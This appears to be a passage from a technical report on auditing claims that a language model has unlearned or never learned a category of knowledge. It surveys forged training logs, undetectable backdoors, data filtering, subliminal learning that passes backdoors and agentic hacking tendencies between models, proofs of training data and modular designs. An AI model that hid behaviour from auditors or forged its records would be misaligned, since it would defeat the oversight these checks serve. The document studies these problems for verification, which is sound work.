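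Evidence from image models suggests that joint effects also arise in ordinary training. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared two ways of explaining AlexNet, an early image classifier. One described individual neurons, and the other described principal components, which are patterns of activation across many neurons. The neuron-based explanations captured less of what the network did and were harder for people to understand. The comparison might give a different result on a newer model, because AlexNet is much older and simpler than current language models, and Cammarata argues that the design of early image models made their neurons unusually messy.

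An audit cannot check every combination of neurons. A model with 460,000 neurons has about 106 billion pairs, which a program testing a million a second could work through in about 29 hours. At the same speed, testing every group of three would take more than 500 years, and there are about 10^50 groups of ten.

Most of these groups presumably do nothing interesting together, so the auditor can look for the ones that do. Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, which greatly narrows the search. However, neurons interact differently in different contexts, so the tracing shows only the combinations that appear in the texts the auditor has chosen. An auditor who never tries a text that activates both the pointed-object neuron and the sock neuron may describe each correctly but miss what they do together.

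## What inspection of the weights cannot establish

Even an auditor who understood every neuron and combination of neurons could not answer some questions from the weights. Different training data can produce the same weights. Some properties of a network may take too long to compute. In certain kinds of network, a dishonest developer can hide a behaviour from every practical test.

### The same weights from different data

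To check the provenance claim from the weights alone, an auditor has to infer the training data from the finished model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that this can't work in general, because training with a record and training without it can produce the same weights.

The reason is that each training step averages over a batch of documents. If each step moves the parameter in the earlier one-parameter model halfway towards the batch average, a batch containing the numbers 4 and 10 moves it from 0 to 3.5, and so does a batch containing 6 and 8. A developer who used the first batch could claim to have used the second, and nobody could refute this from the final value or even from a record of the parameter after every step, since the values would be the same for both batches.

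Suppose the developer hands over a training log, which lists the weights θ_t before each step and the batch B_t for that step. The auditor repeats every step and accepts the log if

‖θ_{t+1} − g(θ_t, B_t)‖ ≤ τ

each time. Here g is the training rule, ‖·‖ measures the distance between two sets of weights, and τ is a small tolerance. The auditor needs some tolerance because computers round numbers, and two machines may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different totals. If the developer can replace every batch that contains a certain record and the log still passes, the same model counts as trained with the record and as trained without it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, and that outsiders have to be able to check the procedure.

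Large batches make substitution easier. Suppose the updates from single documents vary around their mean with total variance σ². The average over b documents then differs from that mean by more than τ with probability at most

σ² / (b · τ²)

Two batches that are both within τ of the mean are within 2τ of each other, so one can replace the other. If σ is 0.01 and τ is 0.001, a batch of 10,000 documents is within τ of the mean at least 99% of the time. Thudi and colleagues use this to prove that, for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger one that an entirely different dataset could replace, provided the developer can choose the batch size and keep drawing new data.

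The theorem does not cover a tolerance of exactly zero, and small tolerances require large batches. Lowering τ to 0.00001 in the example raises the batch size to 100 million. In the proof, both datasets also come from the same source. If 1% of that source describes attacks on servers, about 1% of the replacement data will as well. The theorem therefore suggests that a developer could deny having used one particular write-up, but not that it could deny having used the whole category.

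### How feasible the substitution is

Thudi and colleagues also tried this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For training steps that had used a certain image, they looked for batches without it that would produce nearly the same weights. The errors were below 10⁻⁴, and about 10⁻⁶ in the best settings. Whether an auditor would accept them depends on how large the errors in an honest log are.

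*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured the error that arises when honest training steps are repeated. For the same kind of digit-reading network, repeating a step on the same model of graphics card gave errors of around 10⁻⁸. The paper then tested the known substitution methods. When these methods had to replace every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in two of the number formats tested, and about 100 times in a third, less precise format. An auditor who knew the size of honest errors would have caught all of these substitutions.

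Replacing a single example was sometimes much easier. The error ranged from about the honest level to nearly 100,000 times higher. It was lowest when the model already had a low loss on the example, because such an example hardly changes the weights. But a developer must replace the example every time it appears in the log, including early in training, when good substitutes are hardest to find.

Large language models may be more vulnerable to this kind of substitution than these results suggest, since the largest network in the study had only 5.7 million parameters. Language models usually train on their data once, so a document may appear in only one step. Their batches are large, and developers often train them in the less precise format, where the substitutes came closest to passing. Replacing a whole category would still be much harder than replacing one document, because the developer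 would have to find substitutes on other subjects for part of the text in very many batches.

A stricter auditor could demand that the weights match exactly. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced exactly the same weights at a given step. A program can check these conditions quickly. They held at every step the experiments sampled, including steps the earlier method had classed as replaceable. In a talk, Baluta presented the result as a way for courts to settle disputes between artists and AI companies over training data.

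An auditor can reasonably demand an exact match only if they can reproduce the original training conditions. Suliman and colleagues got zero error when they repeated the training on the same hardware and software with an automatic speed-up feature switched off. When they moved the run to a different graphics card, the error from honest retraining rose to about 10⁻⁶, as large as the error in the best forgeries by Thudi and colleagues. An auditor without the right hardware may therefore have to choose between rejecting genuine logs and accepting some false ones.

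Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, offer a more general reason to doubt that forgery is easy. Under certain assumptions, they prove that the volume of usable substitutes for a record shrinks in proportion to

τ^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values that describe a record and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 100, a tolerance ten times smaller reduces this volume by a factor of 10⁵⁰. Random sampling would then almost never produce a substitute, so they argue that a forger would have to use strange-looking data, which statistical checks could flag. This is reassuring for small tolerances. At larger ones it isn't, because Thudi and colleagues found their substitutes among ordinary images from the same dataset.

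Even a perfect substitution shows only that a different training history was possible, and that history may still be very unlikely given the weights. For example, if a model gives a randomly planted number a far lower loss than nearly all the alternatives, that result would be improbable if the model hadn't trained on the number, and a forged log doesn't change this. The weights can therefore be strong evidence that a developer used a record, but they are much weaker evidence that it didn't, since many records leave almost no trace. To support a claim of absence, the auditor needs training records or a proof about the procedure, such as the one proposed in *zkUnlearner* (2025), which is meant to resist two known substitution methods.

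Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, cite this argument as a reason to certify a model's outputs instead of trying to match a retrained model. They would prefer a model that trained on someone's data but is certified not to reveal it over one that never trained on the data but might reveal it anyway. Someone who mainly fears exposure could reasonably agree. But the main kind of certificate they propose holds only if future inputs resemble the ones used to set it up. The 3/n rule has the same weakness, so neither covers an attacker who searches for unusual prompts.

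Alkhatib and colleagues also object that two models with nearly identical weights can behave differently. This is a good objection to measuring unlearning by the distance between weights, but not to the influence standard, which also covers the models' outputs.

### Questions that may take too long to answer

A program could in principle run the model on every possible prompt of a fixed length, but there are far too many prompts. Another program might work out the answer from the weights without trying each prompt, but probably no program can do this quickly for every network.

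Many networks use a function called ReLU, f(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Even the simple question of whether any allowed input makes such a network's output reach a certain value is NP-complete. This means that anyone can quickly check a proposed input, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also solve many other hard problems quickly.

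A logic puzzle shows why. Suppose the puzzle has true-or-false variables, written as 1 and 0, and a list of k conditions such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". The expression

c = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃))

is 1 if this condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and it takes only one ReLU neuron to compute. A network that adds up one such expression for each condition can reach an output of k only if the puzzle has a solution. (If the inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, the network can subtract x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each variable, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1.) A program that could quickly answer the question for every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this kind. Most computer scientists believe that no such program exists, although nobody has proved it.

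Proving that a network lacks a hazardous behavior is harder than proving that it has one. Anyone who finds an input that triggers the behavior can demonstrate it by running the network once. Nobody knows of a similarly short proof of absence that would work for every network.

But NP-completeness is about the hardest cases, and the network under audit may not be one of them. Verification programs take advantage of this by reducing the number of cases they have to check. For a given input, each ReLU neuron is either on (it passes its number through) or off (it outputs zero). Once a program has fixed which neurons are on, the rest of the calculation is linear, and standard methods can solve it quickly. The program first works out the range of numbers that can reach each neuron. If a neuron's number always lies between −3 and −1, for example, that neuron is always off. The program needs separate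 cases only for the neurons that could be either on or off. With 20 such neurons there are about a million cases, and with 60 there are about 10¹⁸, although good programs can rule out many of them together.

These programs therefore work best when the range of inputs is narrow. They typically check whether a classifier's answer could change if every pixel of one image became slightly lighter or darker, and they mostly handle networks much smaller than a leading language model. Checking all possible prompts would leave a huge number of neurons undecided. With 460,000 neurons, there could be up to 2 to the power of 460,000 cases for a single token. Many language models also use smoother functions than ReLU, so the calculation doesn't become linear and the program has to approximate.

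The auditor must also express the question as a numerical condition. That is easy for "the probability of this word exceeds 50%", but nobody has an exact formula for "this text explains how to break into a server". Even a complete answer would settle only the claim about the model's behaviour.

### Behaviour that a developer hides on purpose

A dishonest developer can deliberately make its network hard to check. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by making a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the amount. The bank tests the model and finds nothing wrong.

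Let H be a model from honest training and B a model from the company's dishonest version. The hidden behaviour is undetectable if, for every efficient test T,

|P(T flags B) − P(T flags H)|

is negligible. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Negligible means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. The definition has a black-box version and a white-box version, in which T also receives every weight. Like the influence standard, the definition compares how likely two procedures are to produce a model that a test flags, but it covers only tests that a computer could finish in a reasonable time.

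If an efficient audit passes 95% of honestly trained models, it must also pass almost exactly 95% of models with a white-box undetectable backdoor, meaning one that no efficient test can detect even with access to every weight. The audit's result is therefore almost no evidence of whether a model has such a backdoor.

The black-box theorem covers every kind of classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, and much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the behaviour is hidden from someone who reads the weights.

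The white-box theorems cover much less. They apply to two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, whose weights are drawn at random instead of trained. The first kind uses cosine neurons, and the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The second uses ReLU neurons, and the proof assumes that a group of mutually connected points planted in a random graph is hard to find.

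Neither kind includes language models, because their developers train all the layers. The hidden behaviour is also only a reversed yes-or-no decision, which is very different from a stock of knowledge about attacks. Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such backdoors could survive further training.

### What later work adds

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the trainer of a network with many layers can hold a secret key that turns any input into a different one with an unusually similar output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find any pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as similar, even with full access to the weights. The result requires that the first layer be a fixed random one that compresses the input,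 that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers within a limited range.

They also criticise the 2022 result on cosine networks because its backdoor, though undetectable, gave its owner no real advantage. Someone without the key could efficiently find stronger manipulations of those networks than the key provided.

In the new result, even a test with unlimited computing power can hardly distinguish the dishonest model from an honest one. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the test's probability of flagging a model differs between the two by at most about √(m/n), ignoring slowly growing factors. Compressing the input four times as much therefore roughly halves this bound. An exhaustive search would still find the pairs of inputs, but it couldn't show that anyone had planted them, because honest networks of this kind contain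 such pairs too.

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, prove that a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone who can inspect the weights. The result holds for any training method, but only if developers routinely scramble their finished networks so that nobody can understand them. The proof assumes a powerful cryptographic tool called indistinguishability obfuscation, and extending the result to language models takes a further assumption. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical. A regulator could also refuse to certify a scrambled model.

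For ordinary deep networks, the claim is so far a conjecture. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) conjectures that detection is intractable in practice for modern image classifiers, and supports this with experiments in which several existing defences failed. It also discusses a recent preprint that claims a proof for image classifiers that have already been trained. It objects that the proof compares the tampered model with a clean model whose weights have had random noise added, rather than with the clean model as its developer trained it.

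Eggen and colleagues mention one result closer to the auditor's problem, on hidden behaviours in language models that no efficient attacker can trigger without the key, even with all the weights. These behaviours fall short of full white-box undetectability, so an auditor might notice something odd in the model without being able to find out what it did.

### Whether this makes audits futile

Auditing a model can still be useful despite these theorems, because they are about developers who deliberately hide something, and most leftover knowledge has a different origin. A model learns about server attacks because this helps it predict ordinary text about servers. Nothing in normal training rewards it for making that knowledge available only to someone with a secret key. Unlearning can block the knowledge, but the blocks found so far have been fairly crude. In various experiments, researchers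 recovered answers by running a single training step, removing one direction from the activations, or restoring a few dozen neurons.

Cryptography is also hard to produce by accident. Bogdanov and colleagues observe that cryptographic systems nearly always result from careful design, and that small changes can destroy their security. Their own result is an exception, because an ordinary random layer hides pairs of inputs that give similar outputs and that nobody can efficiently find. An auditor therefore can't rule out accidental hiding, though such pairs are very different from a hidden method for breaking into a server.

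The theorems also limit only what an auditor can conclude when a model passes. An auditor who recovers the knowledge from the model still refutes the developer's claim. Most of the unlearned models studied so far failed some test of this general kind, so audits would have been useful even though none could have ruled out a backdoor.

How much a hidden behaviour matters depends on what the regulator is worried about. If nobody can reach the knowledge without the key, members of the public who download the model are no more dangerous than before, unless the developer shares or sells the key. A regulator who wants to know that the developer itself no longer has a patient's records has more reason to worry. But a developer dishonest enough to hide records in the model could also keep a copy on a disk, which no audit of the model would find.

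### Cancelling a behaviour without finding it

The bank in the example may not need to know whether its model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a user can neutralise some hidden behaviours without detecting them. The bank runs the model on several copies of each application, each with different random noise added, and averages the results. Two applications that differ by much less than the noise then get almost the same result, no matter what the company built into the model. The bank doesn't need the weights for this, and a larger model doesn't require more runs.

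Suppose the company's key changes the loan amount by up to $5, and the bank averages the model's approvals over random changes of up to $500 in either direction. The ranges around the original and altered amounts overlap by at least 99.5%. The average approval rates for the two can therefore differ by at most half a percentage point, so the key has almost no effect.

Adding noise works only if the bank knows roughly how large the company's changes can be. A company that knows how much noise the bank adds can design the backdoor to use larger changes. The bank can respond by adding more noise, but this makes the model's decisions on unaltered inputs less accurate. The method also suits amounts of money and pixel values better than text, where changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

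Further training is a less reliable remedy. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a developer can convert any network into a somewhat larger one that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under ordinary further training. A relearning test on such a network would recover nothing, whatever the network contained. The auditor would at least have a warning, because a normal model's weights start to change at the first training step. If they don't, the auditor should treat the test as invalid, not as a pass.

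Training a new network on the old one's answers may work better. In the black-box construction, no efficient program without the key can find an input on which the tampered classifier and the original give different answers. So if the auditor chooses the inputs and the new network's starting weights, the new network should learn from the same answers the original would have given, and it has no way to pick up the hidden behaviour. It would still learn any leftover knowledge that shows in the old network's ordinary answers.

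## Checking the training data, or building the model so that a category can be removed

Different training data can produce the same weights, so an auditor checking the provenance claim has to look at how the developer made the model. In the simplest case, the developer says that it removed every document about attacking servers before training, and gives the auditor the dataset. The dataset is easier to inspect than a network because anyone can read a document and see what it is about, but the number of documents makes the inspection difficult.

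### How much a filter leaves behind

Suppose the developer collects a billion documents, and 0.1% of them, or one million, belong to the category. A filter that catches 99% of these leaves 10,000, or about one in 100,000 of the remaining documents. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, an auditor using the 3/n rule would have to read a random sample of 300,000 documents and find none from the category. At a minute per document, the reading would take 5,000 hours.

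Even then, the auditor would probably not get the clean sample. If 10,000 documents really remain, a sample of 300,000 will contain three of them on average, and has only a 5% chance of containing none. The auditor can expect one only if the filter did much better than 99%. If it left 1,000 documents, for example, the chance of a clean sample rises to 74%.

The auditor could instead test the filter on documents known to belong to the category. If it catches all of 300 such documents, the same rule puts its miss rate below about 1%. But the 300 have to be a random sample of the category as it occurs in the dataset. If the category makes up 0.1% of the dataset, finding them means reading about 300,000 unfiltered documents. Using documents that are easy to collect, such as published papers, takes much less work, but the filter may miss a larger share of forum posts than of papers.

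The number of missed documents also only roughly indicates what a model could learn from them. Ten thousand news stories that mention a hacked company may teach it very little about hacking, while a single detailed guide on 10,000 websites could teach it a lot. An auditor who finds three missed documents should therefore look at what they contain and why the filter missed them.

### Models trained without hazardous biology

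In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested whether filtering training data produces a model that lacks a category of knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological threats. The main dataset had about 410 million web documents, or 500 billion tokens. A final stage of training added 50 billion tokens that included more scientific text.

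Their filter had two stages. A program searched each document for 6,178 terms that a language model had extracted from papers on hazardous biology. About 92% of the documents in the main dataset contained too few of these terms to need review and went straight into the training set. A small classifier then estimated how likely each remaining document was to be hazardous. The strict version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms, or 8.42% of the main dataset. Even the version that used the most computation added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

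The team tested the models on biology questions from WMDP, some of which can be answered without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, and three other models could all answer about a third of the questions correctly without seeing the question. With those questions removed, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strictly filtered one 35%. When the team hid the options and compared the probabilities of the answer texts, the scores were 36% and 24%, compared with 25% for guessing. Average scores on general tests hardly changed (56.1% and 55.5%).

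O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the papers from which the WMDP questions came. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas many of the unlearned models in earlier studies had recovered within 16 steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training text than computing power.

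The team published the filtered and unfiltered models, so auditors can use the filtered ones as the reference models that most unlearning studies lack.

It is less clear how much hazardous text the filter missed. In tests, the list of terms caught about 98% of hazardous documents. If 0.1% of the 410 million web documents were hazardous, the other 2% would be about 8,000 documents. But the rate may differ for web pages, because most of the hazardous documents in the tests were scientific papers, or lectures, exams and articles that a language model had written from them. One test also included web pages, but the researchers had picked these from pages the list had already flagged, so the test couldn't show how many hazardous pages the list missed. The models' low scores are better evidence that the filter worked.

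Filtering didn't stop the models from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on a chosen subject, prevented this. But no combination of defences held when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the abstract. A developer could therefore make the provenance claim about such a model, but not the behaviour claim.

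O'Brien and colleagues also report that filtering out toxic text is much less effective at preventing toxic behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in only a few documents, but not for general tendencies. If so, a category that appears throughout most human writing should be especially hard to filter.

### A category that runs through ordinary text

Consciousness is probably an extreme example. Some researchers have proposed training a language model on text that never mentions consciousness or similar ideas, to see whether it would still describe itself as conscious. They estimate that computing would cost $3 million to $30 million for a model large enough to give interesting results, and that preparing the data for a trillion-parameter model would cost about $1 million. They want an independent tester to try to sneak mentions of consciousness past the filters.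 They would then publish both the training set and the removed text.

Another researcher has trained models of about three billion parameters for a similar experiment, and plans final models of about eight billion. After about a month of work on the filters, the researcher reported that catching everything was quite difficult. The main worry is that somebody will search the published dataset after a positive result and find documents that are clearly about consciousness. The filters therefore have to meet a higher standard than those in *Deep Ignorance*, where a few missed papers on viruses may hardly affect a model's biology score. Even a few missed essays on consciousness would give sceptics an obvious explanation for anything the model said about its inner life.

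Filters also miss text that conveys the idea without naming it. The larger proposal leaves open, for example, what to do with a biology textbook that describes how organisms react to harmful stimuli. One critic points out that fiction is full of characters who wonder, remember, want things and deceive each other, so the developer again has to choose between deleting most fiction and leaving text from which a model could learn the idea.

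An auditor can verify a claim about words much more easily than a claim about subject matter. A program can search all billion documents for "consciousness", "sentience" and 500 related terms, and prove that none of these terms occurs, with no sampling error. Showing that the terms are absent is much weaker than showing that the dataset contains nothing about consciousness, but two auditors would get the same answer.

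Testing the finished model is also awkward. A model that has never encountered the word "conscious" can't be expected to understand the question "Are you conscious?", so the researcher with the smaller models plans to look for peculiar human intuitions instead. One is that a person can doubt what an experience means but not that they are having it. If the model shared this intuition, it might have developed the idea independently or learned it from text that the filter missed. A useful control would be to filter out an unrelated idea, such as love, and see whether the model reconstructs it as easily.

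### Clean text from a model with a hidden trait

A model may learn something from a dataset that no reader could find by inspecting every document. Researchers call this subliminal learning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) summarises the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues prompted a "teacher" model to have a trait, such as a preference for owls. The teacher then generated text that did not refer to the trait, such as sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on this text acquired the trait.

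In the standard version of the experiment, which *Mechanist* (2026) describes, the researchers discard any output with a possible link to the trait, and the student starts from the same base model as the teacher. A short calculation suggests why the shared starting point matters. Let θ be the weights of the base model and θ + Δ the teacher's weights once it has the trait, where Δ is small. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of slopes that shows how each output changes with each parameter. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

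η · Jᵀ(JΔ)

To see how far this moves the student in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

Δ · η · Jᵀ(JΔ) = η · ‖JΔ‖²

The result can't be negative, so a small training step on any input, even a list of numbers, moves the student towards the teacher or at least not away from it. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's for many other reasons, and the argument fails. The calculation is idealised, because students usually train on text generated by the teacher rather than on its full outputs. The trait may also come from a prompt rather than from a change in the teacher's weights.

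The effect also occurs with ordinary text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students trained on a teacher's faithful paraphrases of such text. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference and by 18.1 points when it contradicted it. According to the paper, the evidence is limited to teachers and students that share a base model, and results for other pairs are mixed.

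*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students can also acquire a backdoor, a better ability to count letters, and a tendency to hack when working as agents, although the effect is sensitive to the exact setup. These results show that an auditor who reads every document can't always tell what a model will learn from them, though nothing the students acquired is close to a body of knowledge about attacking servers.

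The auditor therefore needs to know where the text came from as well as what it contains. In the earlier example, company A trained its model on attack write-ups, and company B trained its own model only on text from A's model. If B's model started from its own random weights, there is little evidence that knowledge of attacks would pass to it through everyday programming answers. If both models started as copies of the same base model, the auditor should test B's model even if the answers contain nothing about attacks. The auditor should also test A's model, since any trait passed to B's model would have to come from it.

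The test should also cover related traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured preferences for 30 colours and found that students often picked up traits similar to the teacher's. In some cases, a related trait grew more in the student than the teacher's own trait did.

### Proving which data the developer used

A dishonest developer could show the auditor a clean dataset and train the model on a different one. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights.

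Such a proof can begin with the developer committing to a dataset. A cryptographic hash turns a file into a short number, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same number. Before training, the developer hashes every document, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs and hashes the results until one number is left. The auditor keeps that number. If the auditor later asks for one of a billion documents, the developer supplies it with about 30 other hashes, and the auditor recomputes the final number to confirm that the document was in the committed dataset. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes hash trees like this for checking training.

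*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a method in which the developer saves the training code and settings, the sequence of data batches, and regular snapshots of the weights during training. The auditor later checks these records as they would a training log, but repeats only the training between chosen pairs of consecutive snapshots.

Suppose snapshots divide the training run into 1,000 stretches, and the developer secretly used other data in 100 of them. An auditor who repeats 30 stretches at random has about a 96% chance of catching at least one, using about 3% of the original computation. If the developer cheated in only one stretch, the chance is 3%, and the auditor would have to repeat 950 stretches to raise it to 95%. That one stretch could include many training steps on attack write-ups. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) mentions a proposal to check the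 stretches in which the weights changed most, but notes that no method yet had a formal guarantee of security.

The auditor also has to check the starting weights, because a developer could train on attack write-ups first, then present the resulting weights as the beginning of an honest run. Choi and colleagues propose a way for the developer to commit to a random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. If the seed determines the starting weights, the auditor can regenerate them. If it also determines the order of the data, the developer can't easily forge a training log by choosing convenient batches.

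Their other method needs no retraining. A model fits a document better just after training on it, so its loss on that document dips and then partly recovers. The auditor can look for these dips in the saved snapshots to check whether the developer used the documents it listed. An auditor could also test known attack write-ups that are not on the list, and a dip on those would suggest that the developer had trained on hidden data. In their experiments, the procedures caught every attack then known from earlier work on proofs of training.

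These checks require a lot of storage and cooperation. One snapshot of a model with 100 billion parameters takes 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so 1,000 snapshots take 200 terabytes, and the training program's records add more. The developer will also want to protect its data and weights, so *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests running the checks on a computer cluster that can't communicate with the outside world and keeps nothing afterwards. It adds that repeating training exactly is technically hard, especially for reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own scored attempts. An auditor who can verify only the first stage of training can't rule out that data in the category was added later.

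Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the developer's account of each step. However, *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes existing proofs as computationally demanding, and some work only for tiny networks. It notes that most statistical checks can show that a developer used certain data, but not that the developer didn't. The paper presents a method meant to prove either one, with formal guarantees.

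All of these methods link the weights to a dataset. Someone still has to establish that the dataset contains nothing from the category, so the filtering arithmetic applies even if the proof of that link is perfect.

Developers currently disclose much less than an audit of the training data would need. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported that they could find no such summary from leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. They found five summaries, mostly from open-source projects, and four met their standard. Even a good summary would not let an auditor check individual documents.

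### Retraining only the affected part

A developer that expects deletion requests could divide its data into, say, 20 parts called shards, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers by a vote. To delete a record, the developer removes it from its shard and retrains only that shard's model. This design is called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer can save more work by dividing each shard into slices and saving a snapshot of the model after training on each one, so that retraining can start from the last snapshot taken before the record's slice.

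The auditor's task is relatively simple, because retraining without the data meets the influence standard exactly. The auditor has to confirm that the record was in only one shard, that the developer retrained that shard's model, and that the models don't share any component trained on the record. If all 20 models started from the same pretrained language model, and it had already trained on the record, retraining one shard's model wouldn't remove the record's influence.

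SISA works much less well for a category. If k documents fall at random into S shards, the expected share of shards that contain at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/S)^k

With 20 shards, one document affects 5% of them, ten affect about 40%, and 100 affect more than 99%. A developer asked to remove thousands of attack write-ups would have to retrain everything, unless it had put them all in one shard from the start. Running 20 models for every answer also takes a lot of computation, and each model is trained on only a twentieth of the data.

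### Modules that the developer can delete

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose sorting by category inside a single model. Their method, GRAM, adds small groups of neurons called modules to every layer, with one set for each category. The output of the modified part of a layer is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + m₃E₃(h_in) + …

Here E₁ is the shared core, E₂, E₃ and so on are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on cybersecurity text, the core and the cybersecurity module both help predict the next word, but the training program mainly updates the module. After training, the developer can delete the module, which removes most of the model's cybersecurity knowledge if the method works.

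How much knowledge of the category remains after removal depends on how often text from the category also updates the shared parameters. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies this by describing the shared parameters as frozen while the model learns from such text, but in the main experiments, 30% or 50% of the batches of this text also updated them.

Roland and colleagues varied this share in small models trained on children's stories, using story topics as categories. The table shows the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict the stories equally well, so a value of 1 means the model predicts them as well as a fully trained ordinary model.

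| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, 0% of category batches update the core | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| GRAM, 30% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GRAM, 100% | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Filtering before training | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt (unlearning after training) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

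Even the filtered model reaches 0.78 on the removed topics, because it learns most of the same language from stories about other things. At 30%, GRAM removes the topics about as well as filtering does. At 100%, further training almost fully restores performance on the removed topics, as it does after MaxEnt. The developer has a reason to allow some leakage, because the model gets better at everything else when the core can learn from all the text.

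A second route for leakage remains even at 0%. On some batches of general text, the training program switches on a random module and updates it together with the core. The core then adapts to what the module has learned, so the category can influence the shared parameters indirectly. This doesn't mean that usable knowledge reaches the core, but a developer can't make the provenance claim about a GRAM model and would need separate evidence for the influence claim.

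The results on more realistic text were similar. The team trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Deleting modules worked about as well as filtering, including after further training on half a million tokens from each removed category. This held for models of up to 5 billion parameters when they were compared with ordinary models of the same size. Roland and colleagues caution that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

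GRAM may be most useful when the filter is unreliable. When the researchers hid the labels of half the training data, filtering left the unlabelled hazardous text in, and the resulting model scored 0.85 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. They suggest that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text about it. But they hid the labels at random, whereas a real filter tends to miss particular kinds of document. If it misses every forum post, the module might not absorb what the model learns from those posts.

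An auditor of such a model should ask how often the category updated the core and run a relearning test with the module deleted. The auditor also has to confirm that the developer deleted the module from the released file, because if its contribution was only set to zero, turning it back up to one restores the capability in full. The auditor should also check any training done after the module's removal, because Roland and colleagues don't yet know how instruction tuning affects the separation. Their evaluations measured how well the model predicts text, so they don't show directly whether a model could help with an attack.

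An auditor could more easily certify a simpler design, in which the developer trains the core only on filtered text, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each hazardous subject. The core is never trained on documents the filter catches, so its training data can support the provenance claim, subject to the filter's errors. In the experiments with full labels, this design performed about as well as GRAM. It did worse when half the labels were missing and when several add-ons were active at once.

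### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, propose a method for a model that has already learned the category. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method to the model, then trains a new model with random starting weights to imitate its outputs. The new model learns the old one's behavior but doesn't inherit its weights, where knowledge of the category may remain hidden.

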